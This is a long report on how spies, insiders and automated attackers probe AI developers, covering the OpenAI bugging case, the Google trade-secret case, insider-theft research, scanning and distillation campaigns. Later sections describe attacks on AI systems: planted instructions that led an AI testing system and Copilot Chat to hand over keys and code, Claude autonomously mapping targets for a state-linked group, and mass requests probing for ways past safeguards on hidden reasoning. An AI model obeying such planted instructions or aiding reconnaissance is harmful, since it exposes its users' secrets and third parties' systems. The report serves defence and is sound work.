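DCSA points out in its *BTAC Bulletin* (2025) that legitimate employers respect limits on discussing classified and sensitive information during job negotiations. An honest recruiter may ask an engineer what size of team they have led, but will accept that some of the work is confidential. Someone who keeps pressing for confidential details is either a spy or a bad employer, so the engineer loses little by ending the conversation.

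### Applicants and fake remote workers

Outsiders can also question a developer's staff by applying for a job themselves. Interviewers normally invite questions, and an applicant who asks how a team works or which tools it uses seems keen. Even an applicant who doesn't get the job may learn more about the company. Honest applicants ask the same questions because they need the answers to decide whether to accept an offer.

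An applicant who is hired gains access as well as answers. RAND calls this candidate placement. A well-resourced state may train its own people for years to be strong candidates for sensitive posts, sometimes before choosing a target. RAND's researchers consider the method costly but highly effective. Their level 3 benchmark adds screening for new hires, but they say planted employees remain hard to detect, and they rely on compartments to limit what any one of them can reach.

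Outsiders can get inside a company by being hired as remote workers under false pretenses. The Sociable's *AI scams targeting businesses are surging* reports that KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, unknowingly hired a North Korean operative for a senior IT post. The candidate had a convincing résumé and background and passed several video interviews. KnowBe4 became suspicious only when the laptop it had sent out began loading malware as soon as the new employee received it.

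Sanny Liao, co-founder of Fable Security, told the site that about half of the security leaders she had spoken to were already facing fake applicants. Her sample is informal, and she sells protection. She recommends having somebody check a new employee's identity in person, which is easy to do but would not catch a planted candidate who uses their real name.

AI developers have added thousands of employees quickly, and their staff often move between rival companies, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 carried by Mint.

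### Approaches to AI staff

Attention to this problem is fairly recent. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said that some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years, but investors were pressing new companies to launch products.

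By 2026 former officials were describing AI companies as a leading target for spies. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies building the most advanced models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the witnesses thought American counterintelligence had fallen behind. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect AI, but it hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology. For now, the developers' own staff have to spot most approaches by outsiders.

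OpenAI trains its employees to recognize spies who approach them for information. In one training scenario, according to Mint, a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground makes small talk with an OpenAI employee, also there with a child, and asks about their work. Mint doesn't say whether this happened. Trainers also warn about people who offer money, listen in cafés or use romance to get close to a target. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

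OpenAI tells employees to leave clothes with the company logo at the office, use privacy screens on public transport, and wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has compromised the cleaning or kitchen staff. Strangers can identify employees by the logo, so leaving it off prevents some conversations.

*Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*, a Ynetnews summary of reporting by The Times, describes approaches by investors, analysts, businesspeople and academics as well as seduction. An intelligence official it quotes calls this "social espionage". These accounts are better evidence of what officials and companies fear than of how often such approaches happen. Mint gives no count of real approaches to AI staff, and some of the people it quotes earn their living from the threat. One of them, Randy Watt, whose firm carries out threat assessments, said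 after the arrest at OpenAI that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no evidence for that ratio.

### What the person asked should do

Official advice is to deflect the question, refer to public material, and report the conversation. An employee can do all three without deciding whether the other person is a spy.

An employee can deflect a question by changing the subject, giving a vague answer, or asking why the other person wants to know. They can also say "I can't talk about that," which most people in the industry will accept. Not reacting to statements is harder to learn. Scharff's method relied on people feeling that confirming something was different from telling it, but an employee who says "yes, more or less" to a guess has still given an answer. Correcting a wrong guess also gives away information, so employees can leave it uncorrected.

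Referring people to public material usually satisfies honest askers, such as academics, and gives a thief no new information. If someone asks how Anthropic controls access to its weights, an employee can point to the company's published description of two-party authorisation and add nothing. Sending the document is safer than repeating what the employee believes is public, because people are bad at judging what the other person already knows, as Rantamäki and colleagues found.

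When an unexpected caller claims to be from IT or HR, Liao advises hanging up and calling back, which works if the employee uses a number from the company directory. An employee can check a recruiter by contacting the hiring company through its own website.

Employees should report the conversation soon, while they still remember it, and include what they said as well as what the other person asked. The Scharff experiments suggest that they will probably underestimate how much they revealed, so it's worth writing down even remarks that seemed trivial. They don't need to confront the other person or investigate, and they shouldn't avoid strangers, since nearly all the people they meet at conferences are harmless.

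One training session is unlikely to be enough. CREST's *The A to Z of Information Elicitation* cites a finding that information campaigns against telephone scams of this kind still worked after one week but were useless after two. OpenAI often repeats its precautions to staff, including on Slack, and that seems sensible. A developer could also time its reminders for the week before a big conference.

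## What does probing by an insider look like?

Someone who gets a job at a developer no longer needs to ask most of the questions an outsider would. Employees learn which team handles finished models and who approves requests because their work requires it. They also have an account, a badge and colleagues who trust them. An engineer who wants to steal files from their own project may not need to ask any questions.

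Even an insider may not know what another team is building, when the executives meet, or which actions the security team records. To find out, they can search company systems, ask a colleague, or walk over and look. The company controls the search tools, cameras and badge logs, so an insider's probing often leaves a record even when nobody notices it at the time.

### Traces that insiders leave

A single search outside an employee's role is a very weak sign of theft, because curious engineers often make such searches and companies move people between projects. Weeks of searches on one subject are a stronger sign if no task explains them, and the employee's manager can usually say whether one does.

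Insiders who want something that isn't in a computer file, such as a conversation between executives, have reason to search room bookings and calendars. Most companies let all staff see room bookings, so these searches set off no access alarm. They become odd when an employee keeps looking up meetings of people they don't work with.

Many honest staff have reason to ask about logs, and so does an insider who plans to copy files. Attempts to falsify the record, such as opening a door with the badge of someone who is elsewhere, are much harder to explain innocently.

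Unusual copying is the trace closest to theft, and the theft may already be under way when it appears. Where the files go is often a more useful clue than how much is copied, since an employee has few good reasons to send confidential files to a personal account. Employees who look into weaknesses to report them leave some of the same traces, but they normally tell somebody at the company what they found.

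### The recording device at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer whose queries about meeting rooms were described earlier, shows how these traces can accumulate. Nearly everything known about the case comes from prosecutors' filings, which no jury has tested. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to CBS News. The criminal complaint, unsealed on 13 October 2026, describes his queries about rooms and calendars. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat dates the queries to between 17 August and 16 September and says he asked for a list of that day's meetings in one particular room.

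Alfozan allegedly ran searches about Saudi meetings in the same weeks, around a visit by ministry officials on 9 September. He also opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarises a Fortune report.

Cameras elsewhere in the building filmed him near the executive conference room where staff later found the recorder. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports nearly a dozen sightings in September, while Kikar HaShabbat reports eight. People walk past rooms for many reasons, and the footage would probably not have seemed suspicious to anyone who hadn't also seen the queries.

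CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that between 24 and 30 September, somebody used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely accessing an audio recorder. Prosecutors attribute these prompts to Alfozan. They are the most incriminating questions in the case, but the company's ordinary staff monitoring would not have covered them because they didn't go through his work account.

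Prosecutors say he plugged the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of the conference room's television on about 28 September. OpenAI's staff found it two days later, during what Antena 3 described as a routine check. The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows anyone installing it. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and which employee had planted it. The company called the device sophisticated, but the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reports that the hardware was a model sold on Amazon for $24.

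OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan going in and looking behind the television on 5 October. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes this footage as him planting the recorder, which can't be right because staff had found it five days earlier. Also on 5 October, he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

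FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, and OpenAI dismissed him.

If the dates are right, 44 days passed between the first room query and the discovery of the recorder. But prosecutors now allege that he recorded meetings throughout September, which would leave only about two weeks of useful warning between the first query and the first recording. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI questioned his searches before staff found the device.

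### The audio, the charge and the defence

Early reports suggested that the recorder had captured nothing. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from its memory card, which prosecutors say Alfozan had encrypted.

On 23 November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that the files included dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, some with AI-generated transcripts, and that he appeared to have sorted them by date and named them by content. Prosecutors said he also seemed to have uploaded some to Dropbox, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. At a hearing the next day a prosecutor said there were 540 recordings in total,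 according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

Investigators have recovered audio from his computer but not from the hidden device. That device can't have recorded all 160 hours, because it was in the room for at most three days (72 hours) and prosecutors date many of the recordings to earlier in September. If the dates and totals are right, he must have used other recorders or planted one earlier. According to CBS News, his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder. Many of the 540 files may be unrelated to OpenAI, since prosecutors link only dozens of them to the company.

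The indictment of 27 October accuses him of intercepting oral communications and doesn't mention trade-secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. The maximum sentence is five years. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week or so later, one of them said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because under American law possessing a trade secret is theft only if the person intends to benefit someone other than the owner.

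In an October filing, prosecutors wrote that the engineer might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him to an AI venture in the kingdom, and that he replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. That exchange could have been part of a foreign recruitment effort or an ordinary job offer to a well-known engineer.

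His lawyers say he bought the tickets for the flight more than two weeks before the alleged installation, so that the family could spend his parental leave in Saudi Arabia after the birth of his son, according to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. Prosecutors emphasised that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the day after the arrest. The defence replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. His lawyer also says that he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. These points bear on whether he was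 spying for a state, but they don't explain why a recorder was behind the television, which his lawyers have yet to explain fully in public.

On 24 November Alex Tse, the magistrate judge who had refused bail in October, released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor, keep to a curfew, stay in northern California and not contact OpenAI's employees, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026), but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

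### Linwei Ding at Google

The Google case has reached a verdict, so its facts are better established. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs AI models. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the networking hardware that connects them.

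He took material close to his own work, and the published accounts don't mention him asking colleagues about security. Prosecutors alleged that he hid the copying by moving the contents through a note-taking application and saving them in a new format before uploading them, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. A developer that looks only for known confidential files leaving under their usual names could miss this.

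The quantity was also easy to overlook. Two thousand pages over a year is about eight per working day if he copied at an even pace, which is fewer than many engineers read in a morning. The limits on outgoing data that slow the theft of model weights would not slow copying on this scale.

By June 2022, soon after the uploads began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He travelled to China in October 2022 and November 2023 for business meetings and an investor conference. Google could in principle have learned of his second job from the conference, which was much more public than his uploads.

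Google learned of some uploads in December 2023, and an internal investigator questioned Ding. He said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. Engineers do keep such records, so the answer wasn't absurd. Prosecutors alleged that in the same week he had a colleague scan his badge at the office three times to make him appear present, and that he soon booked a one-way flight to Beijing. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Afterward, Google found out about his presentation to investors, and FBI agents searched his home and his cloud account.

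Police arrested the former Google engineer in March 2024. On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, in what the FBI called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison. On 1 September Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day, with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

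### The two cases compared

| | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (allegations) | Linwei Ding, Google (convicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Conversations between executives, officials and partners | Technical documents about AI infrastructure |
| Access to the target | None; he had no authority to enter the room | Inside Google's network, close to his own work |
| Visible beforehand | Queries about rooms, calendars and Saudi meetings; repeated presence near the room | Uploads to a personal account; trips to China; a second job |
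| What exposed him | Staff found the recorder, then a camera and an unattended bag pointed to him | Google learned of his uploads, then of his investor presentation |
| Time from first known trace to exposure | About six weeks | About 19 months |

Most of the other differences come from the difference in access. A person who already has the documents can start copying them without gathering information first, so a defender has to catch the copying itself. But a person who wants to hear a meeting they can't attend first has to find out when and where it happens.

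In both cases the company had relevant records well before it acted on them, but the records were ambiguous. Google would have seen an engineer handling documents in his own field, and OpenAI would have seen an engineer asking where people met. This behavior became plainly suspicious only when combined with other evidence, such as the Google engineer's title of chief executive in China or, in the OpenAI case, a recorder behind a television.

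Two cases are too few to show how common either pattern is. Both also ended in arrests, and a more careful insider might leave fewer traces than either man did.

### What research on insiders has found

Larger collections of cases suggest Ding's pattern is the more common one. CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has gathered cases of insider crime since the early 2000s. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues examined 48 thefts and described two kinds of thief. The "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes work they feel is partly theirs, often to a new job. The "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues to collect more than one person could reach. This second kind has more need to probe, because they have to find out who holds the missing pieces and who might be willing to help.

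*Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Shaw and Stock, 2011), a review for the security company Symantec, drew on CERT's work and reported that 75 percent of the insiders stole material they had permission to open. An alarm for forbidden files would therefore have missed most of these thefts. Watching for searches outside an employee's role would mainly help with the remaining quarter, although an employee with permission can still stand out by opening far more files than usual.

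About 65 percent of the thieves had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company when they stole. About 20 percent were recruited by an outsider who wanted the data, and 25 percent passed it to a foreign company or country. Fifty-four percent sent the data out over a network, for example by email. Non-technical employees discovered most of the thefts, which is a reason to teach receptionists and office managers what to report as well as buy monitoring software.

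These numbers come from cases at least 15 years old in which the thief was caught. Few involved anything like an AI developer, where internal tools can search most of a company's documents in seconds. The share of thieves who needed permission they didn't have could be higher now at companies that compartmentalize research, or lower at companies that let all employees read everything.

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), by Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers, describes how employees come to harm their employer. The "critical path" begins with personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or trouble getting along with people. Stress from work, money or family comes next. The employee then starts to behave in ways that worry other people, and the organisation responds badly, for instance by ignoring the behaviour or abruptly dismissing the person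 without considering what they might do. The risk grows as these factors accumulate. Probing would belong among the worrying behaviours, fairly late on the path.

The model is useful because it includes the employer's response in its explanation of why insiders steal. If a manager notices that an engineer under strain has begun to search other teams' files, a conversation may reveal an innocent reason or solve the underlying problem. An accusation could lead an engineer with a grievance to steal. But the model doesn't give probabilities, and many people go through debt, divorce and conflict at work without stealing anything. Staff would also learn to hide these troubles if their company treated them as evidence.

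The path fits Ding poorly, at least on the public facts, which describe an ambitious man with investors to impress and include little about stress or conflict at Google. CERT's figures also suggest that the path is a poor fit for many thieves, since many had a new job waiting and might have seemed content. Managers who look only for unhappy employees would overlook them.

### Staff who are about to leave

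Insider thefts cluster around departures. Shaw and Stock reported that more than half of the insiders stole within a month of leaving. Companies can review what each departing employee has copied in the last 30 days, which takes little effort and treats everyone who resigns alike.

That review would have missed most of what Ding did. His main series of uploads ended in April 2023, about eight months before he resigned, and the final download went from his personal cloud account to his personal computer. A review of the previous two years would have covered all of the uploads, but it would also have turned up far more harmless copying to explain.

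An employee may be planning to leave without having resigned. Alfozan was about to start two months of parental leave, and prosecutors say his notes suggested that he planned to retrieve the recorders before he left the company. Parental leave and a trip home to show relatives a new baby are very ordinary events. A developer that investigated every foreign employee who made such a trip would insult many people and probably learn nothing.

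Travel matters more once a company has other evidence, because an investigation can end when the suspect leaves the country. In an earlier case, Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. His former colleague Ahmad Abouammo stayed and was convicted in 2022. Prosecutors cited Alzabarah's departure when they argued against bail for Alfozan, and noted that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. Ding booked his flight to Beijing soon after Google's investigator questioned him, so a company that confronts a suspect before securing the evidence may have only days to act.

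Most departing researchers take nothing except what they remember. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, bans most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. A developer there can forbid a former engineer to disclose its secrets, but it can't stop them from working on the same problems for a rival. Search logs and cameras won't show what the engineer remembers, including which methods failed.

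## How are networks and AI systems themselves probed?

Contact with a developer's computers usually leaves a log. Servers can record every connection, failed login and query, and companies that sell access to AI models keep similar records of how customers use them. Defenders therefore rarely lack data about this kind of probing, but they have more trouble deciding which data matter.

### Scans, stolen passwords and false support requests

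A scan is an automated attempt to connect to many internet addresses and note which ones answer and what software they run. It can show an attacker which of a company's systems are reachable from outside and whether any has a known flaw. Academic researchers, insurers and companies checking their own systems also run scans for legitimate purposes.

DCSA has reported more than 20 million scans of American defence contractors, some of them after press coverage. Reviewing them at one minute each would take an analyst about 167 years of full-time work. Security teams use software to sort scans, but a scan contains little information about who sent it or why. An amateur trying thousands of companies at random sends much the same traffic as a state that has picked one target, and the traffic may come from a rented or hijacked machine.

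Scans that follow press coverage are a little more informative, because the timing suggests somebody read about a company and then looked it up. Attackers can automate the lookup. Anthropic's report on misuse of its model Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public material such as American government contract postings. A separate routine looked for exposed systems, compared them with known flaws, and used the results to widen the next search. An AI developer can probably expect more scans in the week it announces a model, though the news will also attract people who are only curious.

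A scan is stronger evidence when it touches a system whose address the company has never published, or when the same machine later logs in with an employee's password.

Attackers often test whether a stolen password or access key still works. Anthropic's report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for keys that programmers had left in the code, and checked the keys automatically. The owner of a working key might see only one successful login from an unfamiliar place. A run of failed logins is easier to notice, but forgotten passwords cause those too.

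Probing may also give defenders little time to respond. In one intrusion, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

In a false support request, the attacker poses as an employee who has lost access, or as the support staff who can restore it. The ShinyHunters affiliates used phone calls, emails and lookalike web addresses to trick employees into letting them in. Support desks get genuine requests like these every day. Even a caller who fails may learn what the desk checks, so staff should report failed attempts too.

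### Probing through suppliers

Attackers can also learn about a developer by studying its suppliers. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible for every class of attacker, because most AI development depends on open-source code that anyone can contribute to. They rated hardware tampering as much harder for the weaker classes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Probing before such a theft would appear mainly in the provider's logs, which its customers couldn't see.

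Some of the suppliers that attackers compromise have no obvious connection to software. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels. It combined guest records with data from guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including drone manufacturers. An engineer from an AI developer might be exposed in the same way at a conference hotel, without anyone asking them questions.

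The most relevant case for AI developers involves a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 and who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. The attacker planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system handed over the access keys it held. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed.

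Each of the 30 companies might have seen only one odd submission to a testing system. If several had compared notes, they could have recognised the same method within days. The same problem arose with the five employees and their five harmless questions, but here the people who would need to compare notes work for competing companies.

Attackers can also learn from other people's probing. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions, the reports that researchers file for a reward when they find a flaw. The same attacker claimed to have earned legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

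### What AI providers see of reconnaissance

When attackers use AI to study a target, the AI's provider gets a record of that activity that the target doesn't have. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude scanned and mapped dozens of internet-facing services for the group and decided what to probe next without waiting for a human. People chose the direction and controlled the final extraction of data.

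Because of that division of labour, broad, persistent reconnaissance is weaker evidence of a large and skilled team than it used to be. RAND's scale of operational capacity still ranks attackers partly by staff and money. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation, and its September report describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties and media using stolen keys to AI services. Stolen keys also hide the user, because the activity appears under the name of the customer whose keys were stolen.

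*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts had used Claude at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to final damage. The most common use, by 560 accounts, was writing malicious software. Over the year, requests shifted towards work inside a victim's network, and attempts to identify the accounts on a system rose by 8.9 percent.

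The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of different techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). Accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Asking a wide range of hacking questions was therefore a weaker sign of danger than asking questions that only made sense for someone already inside a network.

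These figures cover only the attackers Anthropic caught and had enough detail to classify. Someone who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computer would not appear in anyone's statistics.

OpenAI's published cases show how much people reveal to a chatbot. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how OpenAI uncovered a front organisation in Latin America, partly through internal reports its operators had written with ChatGPT. The case concerned propaganda, not theft, but it also shows that what people tell a chatbot can be unreliable. The operators had asked for help finding incidents they could falsely take credit for, and OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims. Similarly, a person who tells a chatbot that they have mapped a company's network may be lying or boasting.

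### Asking a public chatbot about its developer

A thief might ask Claude how Anthropic guards its weights, or ask ChatGPT the same about OpenAI, but would probably learn little. A public chatbot answers from its training data, web searches, and whatever its users and operators give it. A developer has no reason to train a public model on its alarm settings or the names of staff on duty, and the model can't look inside the company's systems. A correct answer about Anthropic would include only what the company has already announced, such as two-party authorisation.

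Chatbots sometimes invent plausible details, and one might make up a number if asked about the size of Anthropic's data cap. A thief could waste time on that number, and a security team shown the answer would have to work out whether it had a leak.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents on how the companies' models should behave. Under both, a model can share general and public information about security but should refuse someone who makes clear that they intend harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Most people who ask whether two employees must approve access to weights are students, customers or curious readers, and the answer is public.

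When a thief asks a developer's chatbot about the developer's security, the question may be more useful to the developer than the answer is to the thief. The developer can normally see which account sent a message, when, from what network address, and how the customer paid. It can often see the text too, although some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep it. If someone asks the same chatbot about weight storage, night-time monitoring and named engineers, the developer may be able to see all three questions together.

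But few thieves are likely to do this, because they can ask a rival's chatbot or use a search engine without the developer seeing it. In the Anthropic cases described above, attackers used Claude to study other organisations. The attacker who wanted an unreleased Claude model targeted companies with AI access keys instead of asking Claude about it.

### Internal assistants

An internal assistant is much more useful to a thief than a public chatbot, because it searches the company's own documents. It typically finds passages related to a question and writes an answer from them. If the search runs with the assistant's permissions instead of the employee's, the answer can contain material that the employee isn't allowed to open.

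Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with access to all of a company's code can leak sensitive methods. A suggested line of code may show a programmer a method from a project they can't access, even though they didn't ask about it. Security practitioners at leading AI companies told the researchers they were increasingly worried about such leaks.

Suppose a developer divides its research into ten projects and clears each researcher for two. Someone who steals one researcher's account can read only those two. But if an AI assistant can read all ten and doesn't check who is asking, the thief can get answers about all of them. This undoes much of the compartmentalisation that RAND's experts agreed on, even though the formal access rules haven't changed.

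An assistant that searches only the documents each employee can already open avoids most of this problem. That fix doesn't work for information the developer has trained into the model, because the model's weights don't keep a separate permission for each document. The developer would have to leave sensitive projects out of the training data or restrict who may use the assistant.

Even a well-restricted assistant can help with probing, as the queries alleged in the OpenAI case suggest. A poorly restricted one might show an honest employee secret material by accident, so finding such material in someone's chat history doesn't prove that they went looking for it.

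Outsiders may be able to use an assistant without having an account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects. The attacker planted instructions where the assistant would read them, and the assistant followed them with the victim's permissions. GTG-50020's attack on the testing system relied on the same weakness.

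Employees can also leak secrets by entering them into an outside AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude. Anthropic therefore received a Chinese technology company's internal documents without asking for them, including the specifications, organisation and strategic aims of its flagship AI programme. The employee who pasted them in thought the assistant was DeepSeek.

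### Copying a model through its public interface

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending a model very large numbers of questions and training on the replies. The competitor doesn't get the weights, but its own model picks up some of the abilities shown in the answers. Anthropic found in its own research that these gains can be significant with fewer exchanges than some rivals have collected. The competitor's model doesn't inherit the safeguards that make the original refuse dangerous requests.

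RAND lists a more direct attack, model extraction, in which someone works out a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have used ordinary access to recover one component of OpenAI models this way. Experts disagreed widely about how much further the method could go.

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's September report added much larger numbers.

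| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million between May and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million between May and July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
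| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The February total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen individual user could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic looked at what the accounts had in common, since it couldn't have found the campaigns by looking for one very large customer.

A typical request asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send a similar request, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

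Recognising distillation is easier than identifying the company behind it. To do the latter, Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata, and some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which strengthened some of the attributions.

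In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the allegations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies advised providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A start-up that automates its work on its first day could show all three signs, so they are reasons to check an account but don't establish its purpose.

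The advisory has at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out in August 2025 or later. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. China rejects the allegations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American developers have themselves faced complaints about training on pirated books and scraped articles. There is strong evidence that somebody queried Claude on a huge scale through false accounts, which broke Anthropic's terms, but whether this was theft is more debatable.

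Some of these campaigns began with probing in the strict sense. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to get at its detailed reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. Claude rejected most of them. The company then built a larger campaign on the few methods that had worked, so anyone who noticed the tests in time had warning of it. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. A developer that sees such probing stop can't assume that the prober has lost interest, since they may have found an easier target.

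Banning accounts doesn't necessarily end a campaign. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of them together. OpenAI has faced the same problem, and its *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

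Some copying produces no unusual traffic. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries that logged and sold their conversations. These people were asking questions for their own purposes, so their requests could not reveal what a buyer would later do with the answers.

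### AI agents that test security themselves

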